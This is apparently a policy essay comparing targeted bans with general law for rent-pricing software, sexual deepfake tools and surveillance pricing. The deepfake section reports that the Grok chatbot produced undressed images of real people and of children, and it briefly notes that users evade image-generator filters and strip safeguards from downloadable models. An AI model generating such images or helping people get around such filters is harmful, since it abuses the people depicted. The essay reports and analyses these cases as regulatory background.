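Morgan Lewis' *Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Litigation Expands Under New State and Local Laws* (2026) lists fourteen cities and counties that had passed bans by August 2026. After San Francisco's ban, Philadelphia's took effect in February 2025 and Seattle's in July 2025. Bans in Berkeley, Portland, Minneapolis and other places followed in early 2026. The last on the list, in Rockville, Maryland, takes effect in January 2027.

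The table compares what a tenant has to prove against her landlord under the current text of San Francisco's ban, *Sec. 37.10C*, with what she would have to prove under the Sherman Act.

| Issue | San Francisco's ban | Sherman Act |
|---|---|---|
| Software | It performs calculations on competitors' non-public data about local or statewide rents or occupancy, to advise landlords on rents or vacancies | No particular software, though its design may be evidence |
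| Landlord's conduct | Using it when setting rents or occupancy levels in the city | Taking part in an agreement |
| Link to other landlords | None | Usually an understanding among competitors, or agreements with the vendor that harm competition together |
| Harm to competition | None | Market power and effects in a local market, unless a per se rule applies |
| Harm to the tenant | Only if she wants damages as well as penalties | A higher rent because of the violation, and an estimate of how much |
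| Ways out for the landlord | The program only reports aggregated existing rents, or sets limits for affordable housing | Under the rule of reason, benefits that outweigh the harm |

The ban removes the two most expensive parts of an antitrust case, the agreement and the harm to competition.

The tenant still needs to know what the software did in her building, month by month. Morgan Lewis points out that a subscription to RealPage or Yardi doesn't prove that a building used a prohibited function. The companies were changing their products as the bans took effect, and settings differed between buildings. The San Francisco ban started in October 2024, for example, so it never applied to a landlord who switched off the private data that September. The vendor's technical records should show which functions a building used and when, but a tenant can usually get them only after she has sued.

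### Private data or any data

Philadelphia's ban covers software that collects non-public data on prices, supply and occupancy, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). Minneapolis and San Francisco also limit their bans to non-public data.

RealPage says New York's statute covers software that uses only public data, because the definition of a "coordinating function" doesn't contain the word "non-public". RealPage has an interest in making these laws sound extreme, and one of its executives called Seattle's "essentially a total ban on algorithmic pricing", but the wording of New York's definition supports its reading. If RealPage is right, a tenant in New York would not have to prove where the data came from, which was the hardest thing left to prove in San Francisco. The law would also forbid more software that is harmless. According to Devlin's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a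 First Amendment Test*, the judge who blocked part of the statute on free-speech grounds called that decision a "close call".

California's Assembly Bill 325, which took effect on January 1, 2026, combines features of a ban and of antitrust law. It applies to all industries and names a technology, the "common pricing algorithm", which two or more people use and which relies on competitors' data, public or private, to influence prices. But using such an algorithm is illegal only as part of an agreement that restrains trade, or if someone coerces another business into adopting the recommended price. The law also makes it easier to get past the first stage of a lawsuit, because claimants no longer have to allege facts tending to rule out independent action by the competitors. A renter who gets past that stage still has to prove the agreement.

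Software that complies with the federal settlement can still violate a local ban. For example, when a building is missing historical data, the settlement lets RealPage use private data from another owner's building, as long as that building is in a different metropolitan area. The definition in San Francisco's ban includes "statewide" rents. If RealPage priced a new building in San Francisco with private data from another owner's building in Sacramento, a tenant might have a case under the city's ban even though the settlement would allow this.

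### What a 100-unit building could owe

Suppose a landlord used the banned kind of software for all 100 apartments in a building for 12 months, and it added $25 a month to each rent. The tenants would have overpaid by $30,000 in total. The table shows what using the software could cost the landlord under different laws.

| Law | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Federal antitrust law | 3 × $30,000 | $90,000 |
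| Philadelphia, triple damages | 3 × $30,000 | $90,000 |
| Philadelphia, fixed damages | $2,000 × 100, if each tenant has one violation | $200,000 |
| Seattle | Up to $7,500 × 100, if each apartment counts once | $750,000 |
| San Francisco | Up to $1,000 × 100 apartments × 12 months | $1,200,000 |

San Francisco's maximum penalty is 40 times what the tenants lost. A court can set a lower penalty, and a landlord would probably dispute the number of violations. If each apartment gets a new lease once a year, she could argue that she used the software only 100 times, which would reduce the maximum to $100,000. The tenants have the better argument, because the ordinance counts every month in which a violation "exists or continues". The greater risk to them is proof that the software stopped using private data after three months, which would reduce the maximum to $300,000.

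In Philadelphia, a tenant can choose between $2,000 per violation and three times her actual losses. The fixed sum is worth more unless she lost over $667, which would take more than two years at a loss of $25 a month. She also doesn't have to prove her losses to receive the fixed sum.

A landlord can still have more to fear from antitrust law than from a ban. The $90,000 covers only what this landlord's own tenants could claim, but members of a conspiracy are generally liable for all the losses it caused, including those of other landlords' tenants.

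### Lawsuits under the bans

The bans have started to produce lawsuits, but slowly. Morgan Lewis describes a group of cases from July and August 2026, nearly two years after San Francisco's ban took effect:

- In San Francisco, a tenant sued Greystar over its alleged use of RealPage and Yardi products.
- In San Diego, a tenant sued the landlord UDR.
- In Seattle, tenants brought one case against the landlord Essex, RealPage and Yardi, and another against UDR and RealPage.
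- In Philadelphia, tenants brought class actions against Greystar, and against Willow Bridge and RealPage.
- In Providence, the city itself sued Audubon Capital Partners over rents at a building called 95 Lofts.

No court seems to have ruled on the merits of any of them yet.

These cases draw heavily on facts from the antitrust litigation, including landlords' public admissions about their use of the software. This gives tenants much of the evidence they need, but it also means that claims under the bans, which are easier to prove, have so far depended on antitrust claims. A tenant in San Francisco could have sued in October 2024 without proving an agreement, but she would have had to find out for herself which software her landlord used and what data went into it.

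The antitrust settlements may also limit tenants' claims under the local bans. In July 2026, the judge in Tennessee ruled that five attorneys general could seek fines and court orders against RealPage and landlords, but not damages on behalf of residents, because the private settlements barred those claims, according to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*. Greystar, one of the settling landlords, may well argue that tenants who stayed in the settlement also gave up claims under the local bans. The success of that argument would depend on the wording of the releases, and it would not protect Greystar from the penalties a city can seek for itself.

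### Whether the bans suppress useful software

RealPage and Yardi say their software benefits renters as well as owners by making the market more efficient and prices more transparent. Calder-Wang and Kim found that users cut rents more in bad times, which gives this claim some support. Software that detects falling demand early can help owners fill empty apartments sooner, which is good for both owners and renters.

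But most of the bans don't forbid that. A landlord can still use software that studies her own leases, applications and vacancies, along with advertised rents in the neighborhood. RealPage continues to sell its products under a settlement with similar limits, and Willow Bridge may license its own program to others. The Justice Department expects more competition among software companies, because RealPage's huge store of private data had made it hard for others to compete without collecting the same kind of data. If the software is useful because it responds to demand, landlords should keep most of that benefit.

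The objection is stronger for small landlords. A company with 5,000 apartments can train a model on its own records, but our landlord signs perhaps five or six leases a year, far too few to train one. The federal settlement addresses this with an exception for buildings without two years of usable history, which San Francisco's ban lacks. The settlement's negotiators had studied one company's software, so they could fit the rules to it more closely than supervisors writing for every product in the city. But the settlement came 15 months after the lawsuit was filed, and it binds only that company.

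### The four dates

| Date | Antitrust law | San Francisco's ban | New York's ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice publicly known | October 2022 | October 2022 | October 2022 |
| First bound someone | January 2025 (Cortland), November 2025 (RealPage) | October 14, 2024 | December 15, 2025 |
| Enforceable | Through the court, against each company that settled | October 14, 2024 | December 15, 2025, but partly blocked since September 29, 2026 |
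| First penalty or remedy | Limits on Cortland's use of data from January 2025; court approval of the renters' money in October 2026 | None reported | None reported |

For the antitrust route, the second date is the first settlement, since no court had ordered a landlord to stop before then. San Francisco's ban came less than three months earlier and applied to every landlord in the city, while the settlement applied to one company. RealPage accepted limits 13 months after the ban took effect, so *m* in the break-even calculation would be about 13 months for San Francisco, provided that its landlords stopped using competitors' private data in October 2024. The tenant suing Greystar alleges that at least one did not.

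## How fast each route works: sexual deepfake tools and other cases

Renters began suing over rent software two years before San Francisco's ban took effect, so any comparison of speed has to account for that head start. With sexual deepfakes, action under existing law and the push for a ban began at almost the same time. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X found that Grok, its built-in chatbot, would edit a photograph of a real person to make her appear undressed. By the end of January 2026, British and EU regulators were investigating X under existing law, and members of the European Parliament had called for a ban on such tools.

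Grok users needed only a picture and a few words to make a sexualized image. Euronews (2026) put Grok's output in early January at about 6,700 such images an hour, dozens of them involving children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, counts at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse that Grok generated and users could see spread on X. According to Computer Weekly, the researcher Paul Bouchaud identified more than 350 public figures in Grok's images, about a third of them politicians.

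### Ten days to a change, eleven months without a ruling

The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires social networks to assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content, take proportionate measures against it, and remove it swiftly once they know about it. British law already made it a crime to share an intimate image of someone without their consent, including an AI-generated one. Ofcom, the regulator, could therefore treat many of Grok's pictures as illegal content without a new law.

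Ofcom contacted X on January 5, gave it until January 9 to explain itself, and opened a formal investigation on January 12. On January 15, Ofcom (2026) welcomed X's statement that it had taken measures to stop people from using the Grok account to create intimate images.

By X's own account, the change came within ten days of Ofcom's first contact, long before any regulator could have ordered it. It is hard to say how much the law contributed. The law firm CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* describes pressure from Ofcom, California and other regulators, while Euronews attributes the restrictions to the public backlash. Politicians were also making threats. An earlier change had left the feature available to paying users, which the UK's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, called "an insult". In the same statement, included in NEN's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised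 imagery*, she reminded Grok's developer, xAI, that the act includes a power to block services.

The formal case has moved much more slowly. In the week after it opened, Ofcom sent X legally binding requests for information. In February it announced that its researchers would test X and Grok through accounts that Ofcom controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulatory decisions. The investigation also found that X, separately from Grok, was still showing pornography to some accounts whose users had not proved their age. X fixed this when Ofcom raised it. On October 14, Ofcom dropped the child protection part of the case, without a finding, to concentrate on illegal content and finish sooner.

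By early December, Ofcom had not reached even a provisional finding. If it comes to believe that X broke the law, it must send X its reasons and evidence and consider X's reply before making a final decision, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

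The investigation did not cover the separate Grok service, which people can use without going through X. Ofcom (2026) explained on February 3 that the act generally covers a chatbot's pictures only if users can share them with each other on the service, if the chatbot searched the internet to make them, or if they are pornographic. A service has to keep children away from pornographic pictures, but the act gave Ofcom no way to investigate the separate Grok service for creating illegal ones. The UK's data protection regulator opened an investigation of both X and xAI the same day, because making a fake picture of someone uses their personal data. An old law may therefore be quick to apply to one version of a product but useless against another, while a different old law covers both.

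The relevant general law in the EU, the Digital Services Act (DSA), requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. On January 26, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had done this before it built Grok's features into the network (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

The case looks strong. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentions Grok as a risk, and that one classifies the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She concludes from the technical and corporate links between Grok and X that Grok is either part of X or a related system that X had to assess, though X might answer that it is a separate service. Even so, the Commission had not decided the case when she wrote on December 3, 2026.

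Other DSA cases give an idea of how long the Grok case might take. The Commission began investigating X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million for transparency violations in December 2025. In July 2026 it accepted X's proposals to correct those violations, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). The Commission opened an investigation of Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, in April 2024. It issued preliminary findings on scam advertisements on December 3, 2026, according to its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), and Meta can still inspect the evidence and reply. If the Grok case takes as long as the one that led to X's fine, a decision will come in early 2028. Two cases are too few for a confident forecast, but neither suggests that the Commission can decide such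 a case in a year.

### How the EU passed a ban in less than a year

In November 2025, the Commission had proposed a package of amendments to the AI Act, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, mainly to simplify the act. The proposal contained no ban on deepfake tools. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by a Spanish law firm, the ban entered the package during the negotiations. The main dates in 2026 were:

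- January 15: 57 members of the European Parliament called for a ban, as MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026) reported.
- March: the Council and the Parliament each included a ban in their negotiating positions.
- May 7: negotiators for the two institutions reached a deal.
- June: the Parliament approved the text.
- July 8: the two institutions adopted the regulation.
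- July 24: the EU published it, and it came into force three days later.
- December 2: the ban began to apply.

The ban applied 321 days after the lawmakers' call. Reaching a political deal took only about a third of that time, 112 days. Another 78 days passed between the deal and publication, and companies then had 131 days to adapt their systems.

The ban probably moved quickly largely because it was part of a package with a deadline. The package postponed duties for many high-risk AI systems that were due to begin on August 2, 2026, so lawmakers who wanted the postponement had to finish before that date. They finished nine days before it. The eight original bans in Article 5 took much longer because they were part of an entirely new act. The Commission proposed that act in April 2021 with a shorter list of bans, and the final eight began to apply in February 2025, almost four years later.

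The package sped up a ban while delaying other parts of the same act. Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education, now begin on December 2, 2027, and duties for AI built into regulated products begin on August 2, 2028. One reason for the difference is that makers of high-risk systems need technical standards for testing and documentation in order to comply, while someone who sells an app that digitally undresses people can comply by taking it down. The Commission had originally wanted the high-risk duties to begin only once such standards were available.

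Eleven months is fast for the EU, but the problem is older than Grok. Koever (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, writes that sexual deepfake apps had been spreading and causing scandals for years before. If we count from one of those scandals, over fake nude pictures of girls in Spain in 2023, the ban took about three years. The annual review of Article 5 is meant to find gaps in the bans, but it recorded this one only after the negotiators had agreed to close it. Lawmakers can pass a ban quickly once they are paying attention, but in this case they did so only after the problem reached a chatbot on a famous social network.

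### What the ban forbids

The new ban covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without consent. According to the marked-up text from Osborne Clarke, consent must be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit" and must cover that generation or manipulation. A woman who has published nude photographs of herself has not thereby consented to AI-generated ones, and agreement buried in an app's terms of service would be very unlikely to count either.

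This ban does not cover drawings that nobody would take for a photograph, or realistic pictures of adults who don't exist. Photo software may also brighten an existing nude, because an edit does not count as manipulation if it exposes no more of the person and leaves the nature of any sexual activity unchanged. A fake picture of a colleague in a bikini may humiliate her as much as a fake nude, but it is a harder case because someone will have to decide whether it shows "intimate parts".

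A companion ban covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Consent is irrelevant under this ban, and the few exceptions, such as those for law enforcement, depend on national law.

Both bans apply different tests to different people:

| Who | What breaks the ban |
|---|---|
| Provider of a tool meant for making such material | Putting it on the EU market or into service |
| Provider of any other AI system | Doing the same if the system's design makes such material a foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards |
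| Deployer, such as a company or public body | Using a system for the purpose of making such material |

A teenager who uses an app on his own phone to make a fake nude image of a classmate is not a deployer, because the act excludes purely personal use. His conduct has to be handled under criminal law. In the UK, for example, creating or requesting such an image became illegal on February 6, 2026, whatever tool is used.

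For purpose-built tools, the ban is close to a pure rule. A regulator can read the website and upload a test photograph to see the result. The test for other AI systems contains a standard, because their safeguards must be "reasonable and adequate" and must "reliably prevent" the banned material, including when users foreseeably misuse the system. Providers must also correct misuse that they observe or others report. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of safeguards.

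Nobody knows yet how reliable a filter must be. According to Koever, OpenAI and Google already block requests to show a person naked or in a sexual act, but users can get around the blocks. If users make a million attempts a month, a filter that stops 99 of every 100 still lets through 10,000 pictures. The company could come closer to zero by refusing to edit any photograph of a person, but then nobody could use the product to remove a stranger from the background of a wedding picture. A regulator will have to weigh the loss of such uses against the harm from the pictures that get through.

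The Commission's guidelines should help, but companies had to comply before they could read the final version. A draft is open for comment until January 8, 2027, more than a month after the ban began to apply. Companies also had to comply with the original bans before seeing final guidelines, since even the draft appeared two days after those bans began to apply.

The ban would have been fairly easy to apply to Grok in early January 2026. Thousands of users got the same kind of result from simple requests, so the material was plainly foreseeable and reproducible, and any safeguards were not preventing it. After January 15 the case would have been harder, because X could have argued that its new measures were adequate. Under the DSA, the Commission similarly has to decide whether X did enough to reduce the risk. The ban may therefore save less time against a general-purpose chatbot than its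 name suggests, though it would still remove some arguments, such as whether X had to include Grok in its risk reports.

Models that anyone can download raise a further difficulty, because users can remove the safeguards. Koever explains that someone who deliberately does this is responsible for the modified model, which is treated as a new system. This protects a developer who released the original with decent safeguards, and it makes clear whom regulators should hold responsible, although they may not be able to find that person.

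### The first days of the ban

On the afternoon of December 2, nine of the ten most popular "nudification" sites were still online in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). The ten sites received over 38 million visits in October, more than six million of them from the EU. The only one that appeared to be offline was subject to Estonian law. Lena Schilling, an Austrian member of the European Parliament and a target of deepfakes, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras".

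One day is too short to test enforcement, though the sites had known the date for more than four months. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, but a fine has little effect on an anonymous operator outside the EU who never pays it. *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that in the week before the ban applied, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing it.

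The Commission first acted under general law. On December 2 it used the DSA to ask Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep people from reaching the apps, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. These requests show how a ban can make general law quicker to use. Before December, an app store could argue that an image editor was lawful even if some people used it unlawfully. Now the tool itself is illegal if its purpose is to undress people, so the Commission can ask why a store still carries it.

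Vergnolle doubts that adding new provisions is better than vigorously enforcing the existing ones. She has a point about X, because the DSA already applied to it, regulators already had the power to act, and a second law does not give them more investigators. But the DSA's strongest duties apply only to the largest platforms. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, point out that most of the harm occurs on small sites, many of them offshore. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members, 46 of them women, whose names or pictures appeared in connection with deepfake pornography. Manipulated images of eight members, all women, were still online. Many of the others appeared on pages that linked to an undressing app next to their portrait or biography, or only in old search results.

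Shultz and colleagues also object that the older laws apply after the harm is done and rely on victims to find and report the images. Neither the DSA nor the GDPR sets a fixed deadline for removal, whereas new American and British rules require platforms to take such images down within 48 hours. A deadline can speed up removal without banning any tool, because the platform has to act before anyone has decided whether the software was legal, but it can't help a victim who doesn't know the image exists. Michael McNamara, one of the members who steered the amendments through the Parliament, defended the ban as a way to stop the abuse "at source", so that victims would no longer have to discover an image before seeking a remedy.

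### What slows each route down

The grace period was the longest single delay in the EU ban. Companies that run general image generators needed some time to build and test filters, but sites whose only function is to undress people did not. Since the text already distinguishes purpose-built tools from general ones, lawmakers could have banned purpose-built tools from the day the regulation came into force in July and given everyone else until December.

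A ban may also take effect before there is anyone to enforce it. The eight original bans applied from February 2025, but according to Koever, Germany's regulator has been responsible for supervising them only since the summer of 2026. For more than a year, a German company that ignored them faced little risk of action from a regulator. San Francisco avoided this delay by giving enforcement to its existing City Attorney and letting tenants sue. Under the AI Act, the Commission now expects people to be able to enforce the deepfake ban directly in court, which would partly make up for a missing regulator.

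Investigators spend most of their time establishing facts. Ofcom has to find out what X knew, what measures it took and whether they were proportionate, and X holds almost all of the evidence. X then has a right to respond. Ofcom defends the time this takes by saying that decisions need a fair process to "stick", and an appeal court might well overturn a rushed fine. Courts can be slower still. The hiring software case against Workday began in 2023, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

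General law is much quicker when the only doubt is about what a word means. The FCC, which was already studying the subject, ruled on AI voices within weeks of the fake Biden calls because it only had to decide whether a cloned voice is "artificial". Ofcom could not have resolved the Grok case that way, because few people doubt that the worst pictures were illegal and the dispute is about what X should have done to prevent them.

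Interim orders can shorten the wait. While Ofcom is still investigating, it can ask a British court to make payment companies and advertisers withdraw from a platform, or internet providers block it. The court may grant the order only if it is appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm. Ofcom said in February that the law sets a high bar for blocking orders and that it was unlikely to seek them routinely, because of their effect on free expression. They are meant for the most serious continuing violations, so X's announcement of new measures in January probably made one harder to justify. That is reasonable if the measures worked, but it also means a company can avert an urgent order with a quick partial fix.

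Interim orders can also slow bans. New York's rent software statute had been in force for more than nine months when a judge blocked part of it.

These delays affect *m*, the number of months by which a ban comes before a ruling. If the Commission decides the Grok case in January 2028, *m* will be about 13 months for X. A decision against X would not bind the small undressing sites, so for them there is no DSA ruling to compare with the ban's date. The earlier start helps only if the ban prevents harm during those months, and the benefit is small while nine of the ten largest sites stay online.

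The four dates also leave out when the company stops, which may matter more to victims. X says it changed Grok three days into Ofcom's investigation. RealPage had already made the changes it promised by the time it settled with the Justice Department, and Rite Aid turned off its cameras more than three years before the FTC filed its complaint. Each company had a reputation to protect and a lot to lose in court. Such changes can come faster than a ban or a ruling, but a company can reverse them, and they don't bind its competitors. The operators of the undressing sites had no comparable reputation to lose, and the publicity that led X to change Grok did not shut them down.

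For general law, the second date in the table is when a ruling, order or settlement first applied that law to the practice. X already had duties under the Online Safety Act and the DSA, but no decision has yet applied them to Grok.

| Practice and law | Publicly known | First bound someone | Enforceable | First penalty or remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent software, antitrust law | October 2022 | January 2025 (Cortland), November 2025 (RealPage) | Through the court, against each company that settled | Limits on Cortland's use of data from January 2025; court approval of the renters' money in October 2026 |
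| Rent software, San Francisco's ban | October 2022 | October 14, 2024 | October 14, 2024 | None reported |
| Rent software, New York's ban | October 2022 | December 15, 2025 | December 15, 2025, but partly blocked since September 29, 2026 | None reported |
| Face recognition at Rite Aid, FTC's consumer protection powers | 2020 | December 2023 | Against Rite Aid only | Five-year prohibition and deletion of data, December 2023 |
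| Grok's images on X, UK Online Safety Act | January 2026 | No decision yet | No decision yet | None; X says it changed Grok in January 2026 |
| Grok's images on X, EU Digital Services Act | January 2026 | No decision yet | No decision yet | None |
| Sexual deepfake tools, EU ban | 2023 at the latest; Grok in January 2026 | December 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026, where an authority is ready or a victim goes to court | None reported |

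## What each route covers and misses: prices set from personal data

Most prices set from personal data are legal in the United States, unlike the worst of Grok's pictures, so someone who wants to bring a case often has no law to base it on.

Surveillance pricing means using data about a person to set the price that person sees. Suppose a grocery app works out from a woman's web searches that she has the flu and is unlikely to visit another store, so it charges her $6 for a can of soup that her neighbor can buy for $5. The company may have collected the data itself or bought it from a broker. Its software estimates the most she would pay. *Seattle Advances Ban on Surveillance Pricing, Targeting Grocery Giants* (Sundberg, 2026) reports that Kerem Levitas, an adviser to Seattle's mayor, calls this amount a shopper's "pain point". A paper label on a shelf shows everyone the same price, so stores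 can charge personal prices more easily in an app, through coupons, or on digital labels that shoppers read by scanning a code.

### Why general law reaches little of it

A store may usually charge two customers different prices for the same item. The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026), an analysis of that state's ban, explains that state law generally did not regulate such pricing. It mentions only narrow limits, such as a cap on the price of essential goods during an emergency. The federal statute on price discrimination, the Robinson-Patman Act, covers sales to competing businesses, so it doesn't help individual shoppers.

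General law does apply if a seller deceives its customers. In 2022 Target paid $5 million to settle a lawsuit by several California district attorneys, who accused it of showing customers lower prices in the parking lot than in the store, according to *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026). The grocery app in the example has not misled anyone about the price, because it charged the woman the $6 it showed her.

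Discrimination law would help a shopper if an app charged her more because of her race. If the software relied on something correlated with race, such as ZIP code, she would probably need statistics on thousands of other shoppers, much as the job applicants suing Workday do. Privacy law may let her see the data the company has about her, but that data wouldn't show what other people paid. One customer of the Kroger supermarket chain who requested such data under a state law received a 62-page profile, according to Consumer Reports' *Seattle City Council votes to ban surveillance pricing in sale of groceries*.

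The FTC's power over unfair practices, which it used against Rite Aid, looks more promising. The woman could not reasonably avoid a price difference she didn't know about, and an extra dollar can add up to a substantial injury if millions of people pay it. But the agency would also have to show that benefits to others do not outweigh the injury. The company could answer that it charges her neighbor less than it would if everyone paid the same price. The case would then depend on an economist's estimate of what that single price would have been.

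In January 2025 the FTC published early results from a study of intermediaries, the companies that retailers hire to adjust prices by algorithm. Its staff found that these companies could base an individual's price on location, demographics, browsing history and shopping history, and even on mouse movements on a web page or products left unbought in an online cart. Grocery stores were among the businesses using the intermediaries' data. The findings are good evidence of what the tools can do, but they do not establish how often stores charge someone more, or how much more. In October 2026 the agency ordered nine companies, including Uber, DoorDash, Walmart and Target, to answer questions about how they use personal data to set prices and pay.

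A representative of Seattle's chamber of commerce told the city council that retailers there say they do not set prices from personal data, according to KNKX (2026). He added that "price variation is not proof of surveillance pricing". He is right, so anyone who has to prove a violation will need more evidence than a difference in prices.

### What the laws of 2026 cover

Maryland was the first state to directly restrict food prices set from personal data, according to Morgan Lewis' *Maryland Enacts HB 895, Becoming First State to Restrict Personalized Pricing* (2026). Connecticut and New Jersey followed, and then two cities.

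| Law | Sellers and goods | Data | Main exemptions | Penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland, signed April 28 | Food stores of at least 15,000 square feet, and delivery services; food exempt from sales tax | Data linked to a consumer, except public or de-identified data | Promotions, loyalty programs, subscriptions, consent, differences in cost or local demand | Up to $10,000, or $25,000 for a repeat; no private lawsuits | October 1, 2026 |
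| New Jersey, signed July 23 | Anyone selling groceries and certain household goods | Any data linked to a consumer | Differences in cost, public discounts for broad groups, voluntary loyalty programs | Court orders and compensation; shoppers can sue, including as a class | August 1, 2027 |
| New York State, passed in June | Businesses in general | Personal data, such as browsing history, device type, income or location | Legitimate discounts | Civil penalties | None unless the governor signs |
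| Seattle, signed October 5 | Large grocers and delivery services; groceries, diapers, hygiene products and over-the-counter medicine | Personal information, such as race, job status, browsing history or chatbot conversations | Ordinary coupons, open discounts for groups | Lawsuits by the City Attorney and by shoppers | September 1, 2027 |
| New York City, passed November 12 | Retailers and other businesses | Personal data that an algorithm uses | Legitimate, transparent discounts and loyalty programs | Up to $1,000 per violation | Not in force when passed |

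Seattle's council approved its ordinance by seven votes to two, according to KIRO 7's *City of Seattle votes to ban grocery retailers from using personal data* (2026). The sellers, goods, right to sue and start date in the table come from the bill the council took up in August, and the data and discounts come from Lynch's *Seattle Mayor Wilson signs first-of-its-kind grocery pricing law* (2026).

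Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed New York State's bill by November 13, Smalley reports, and advocates worried that she might weaken its wording before signing. She has until the end of the year to decide, according to PYMNTS's *New York Governor Weighs Signing Ban on Surveillance Pricing*. Regulatory Oversight's *New York Passes One Fair Price Act Banning Surveillance Pricing* (2026) describes the bill's protection for discounts and its list of personal data.

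The New Jersey Legislature's *Fair Price Protection Act* (2026), often described as a ban for groceries, defines "groceries and other foodstuffs" to include paper products, household cleaners, health and beauty products, and pet supplies. A supermarket therefore cannot use a shopper's data to set the price of her shampoo or dog food, though it may still do so for a television. The law also does not cover restaurant meals.

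Penalties differ as much as coverage does. A Maryland store that corrects a violation within 45 days of notice faces no enforcement action, so it has little financial reason to stop before the notice arrives. An earlier version of New Jersey's bill let the attorney general recover at least $50,000 per violation, but a June 28 amendment limited this to actual losses. For a single can of soup, that is $1, plus any other penalties that apply. A lawsuit on behalf of thousands of shoppers is the greater threat to retailers. New Jersey is the first state to let consumers sue over surveillance pricing, including in class actions, according to the law firm Skadden (2026).

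### Testing the definitions on four prices

All five texts would generally allow a loyalty price that every member gets, an advertised student discount, and ice cream that costs everyone a dollar more between three and six in the afternoon. All five would forbid the $6 soup price, though Maryland's and Seattle's laws would do so only if the seller is large enough, and Maryland's only if the woman has not consented to the price. These are good results for the drafters, but the definitions have more trouble when the details change.

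The store could raise the soup to $6 for everyone, then send a $1 coupon to every loyalty program member except those its software expects to pay full price. The woman with the flu would get no coupon and pay $6, as before. Maryland's law forbids using personal data to set a higher price, but it exempts promotions and the benefits of any loyalty program that consumers may freely join, so the store would have a strong defense. This weakness could affect most grocery shopping. Kroger told investors that 95% of its transactions involve a loyalty card, according to *Tell the Seattle City Council*, a campaign page by the union UFCW 3000.

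Sundberg reports that Seattle grocers accepted a ban on using personal information to raise prices but wanted to protect discounts. However, any personal price increase can take the form of a discount that some people do not receive. A council member asked whether giving one customer a dollar off based on personal information, and another customer nothing, was individual pricing, and Levitas agreed that it was. Seattle's City Attorney would still let a store highlight deals based on a customer's purchases there, but not based on data about other parts of the customer's life.

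New Jersey allows loyalty programs to offer coupons based on an individual's purchases if joining is voluntary and the program discloses its terms. An earlier version required all members to receive "uniform pricing benefits", but on June 28 legislators changed the requirement to benefits under "uniform terms and conditions". A store might now argue that it treats all members alike because the same algorithm chooses everyone's coupons.

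New Jersey allows an advertised 10% student discount because any member of a broad group can claim it. A store that gives the same discount, without disclosing it, to people whose browsing suggests they are students would probably break the law, even though the students save just as much. The disclosure rule makes sense because a secret discount for students is hard to distinguish from a secret surcharge for everyone else, but it also forbids some harmless conduct.

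New Jersey's ban also covers "any other pricing strategy" based on personal data, with or without an algorithm, and it has no minimum store size. Suppose a corner shop owner regularly takes a dollar off a neighbor's groceries because he knows she has lost her job. Read literally, the law may forbid this because he has not publicly offered the discount to everyone in her position. Maryland avoids this problem by forbidding only higher prices at larger stores, but this also makes its law easier to evade.

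If the app uses the woman's browsing history to overcharge her for tissues instead of soup, Maryland's ban on personal prices no longer helps her, but New Jersey's does. If an airline charges her more because she has been searching for her sick mother's hospital, only the New York laws could apply. New York City's council cited a whistleblower from a large ride-hailing company who claimed that its app charged customers more when their phone batteries were low. If that one person's account is right, a ban limited to groceries doesn't cover customers who are in a worse position than most supermarket shoppers.

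Maryland's definition leaves out publicly available information, so a store could argue that it may use what a shopper has posted publicly online. Seattle's law specifically mentions social media activity. According to EPIC's *New York City Becomes the Latest City to Ban Surveillance Pricing*, New York City's definition requires an algorithm. The ban therefore doesn't cover a furniture salesman who looks at a customer's watch before naming a price.

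New Jersey's act limits a store to one price change in 24 hours only as a condition of the exemption for differences in the cost of serving customers. A store that uses no personal data doesn't need an exemption, so the act doesn't stop it from changing prices every hour. Maryland's legislators considered banning price changes within a business day but dropped the idea. A failed bill in Washington State would also have prohibited surge pricing, according to the state House of Representatives' *House Bill Report HB 2481* (2026). A strict ban on hourly pricing would stop a store from marking down its bread an hour before closing.

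A price that is the same for everyone can still hurt particular people. A nurse who can shop only after work pays the evening price every time. Rob Saka, a Seattle council member, worried that large companies would charge his neighbors in Delridge more because they have fewer stores to choose from. The ordinance may protect them from a personalized price in an app, but Levitas confirmed that prices can differ between stores, so the ban does not apply if a chain raises prices for everyone at its Delridge branch.

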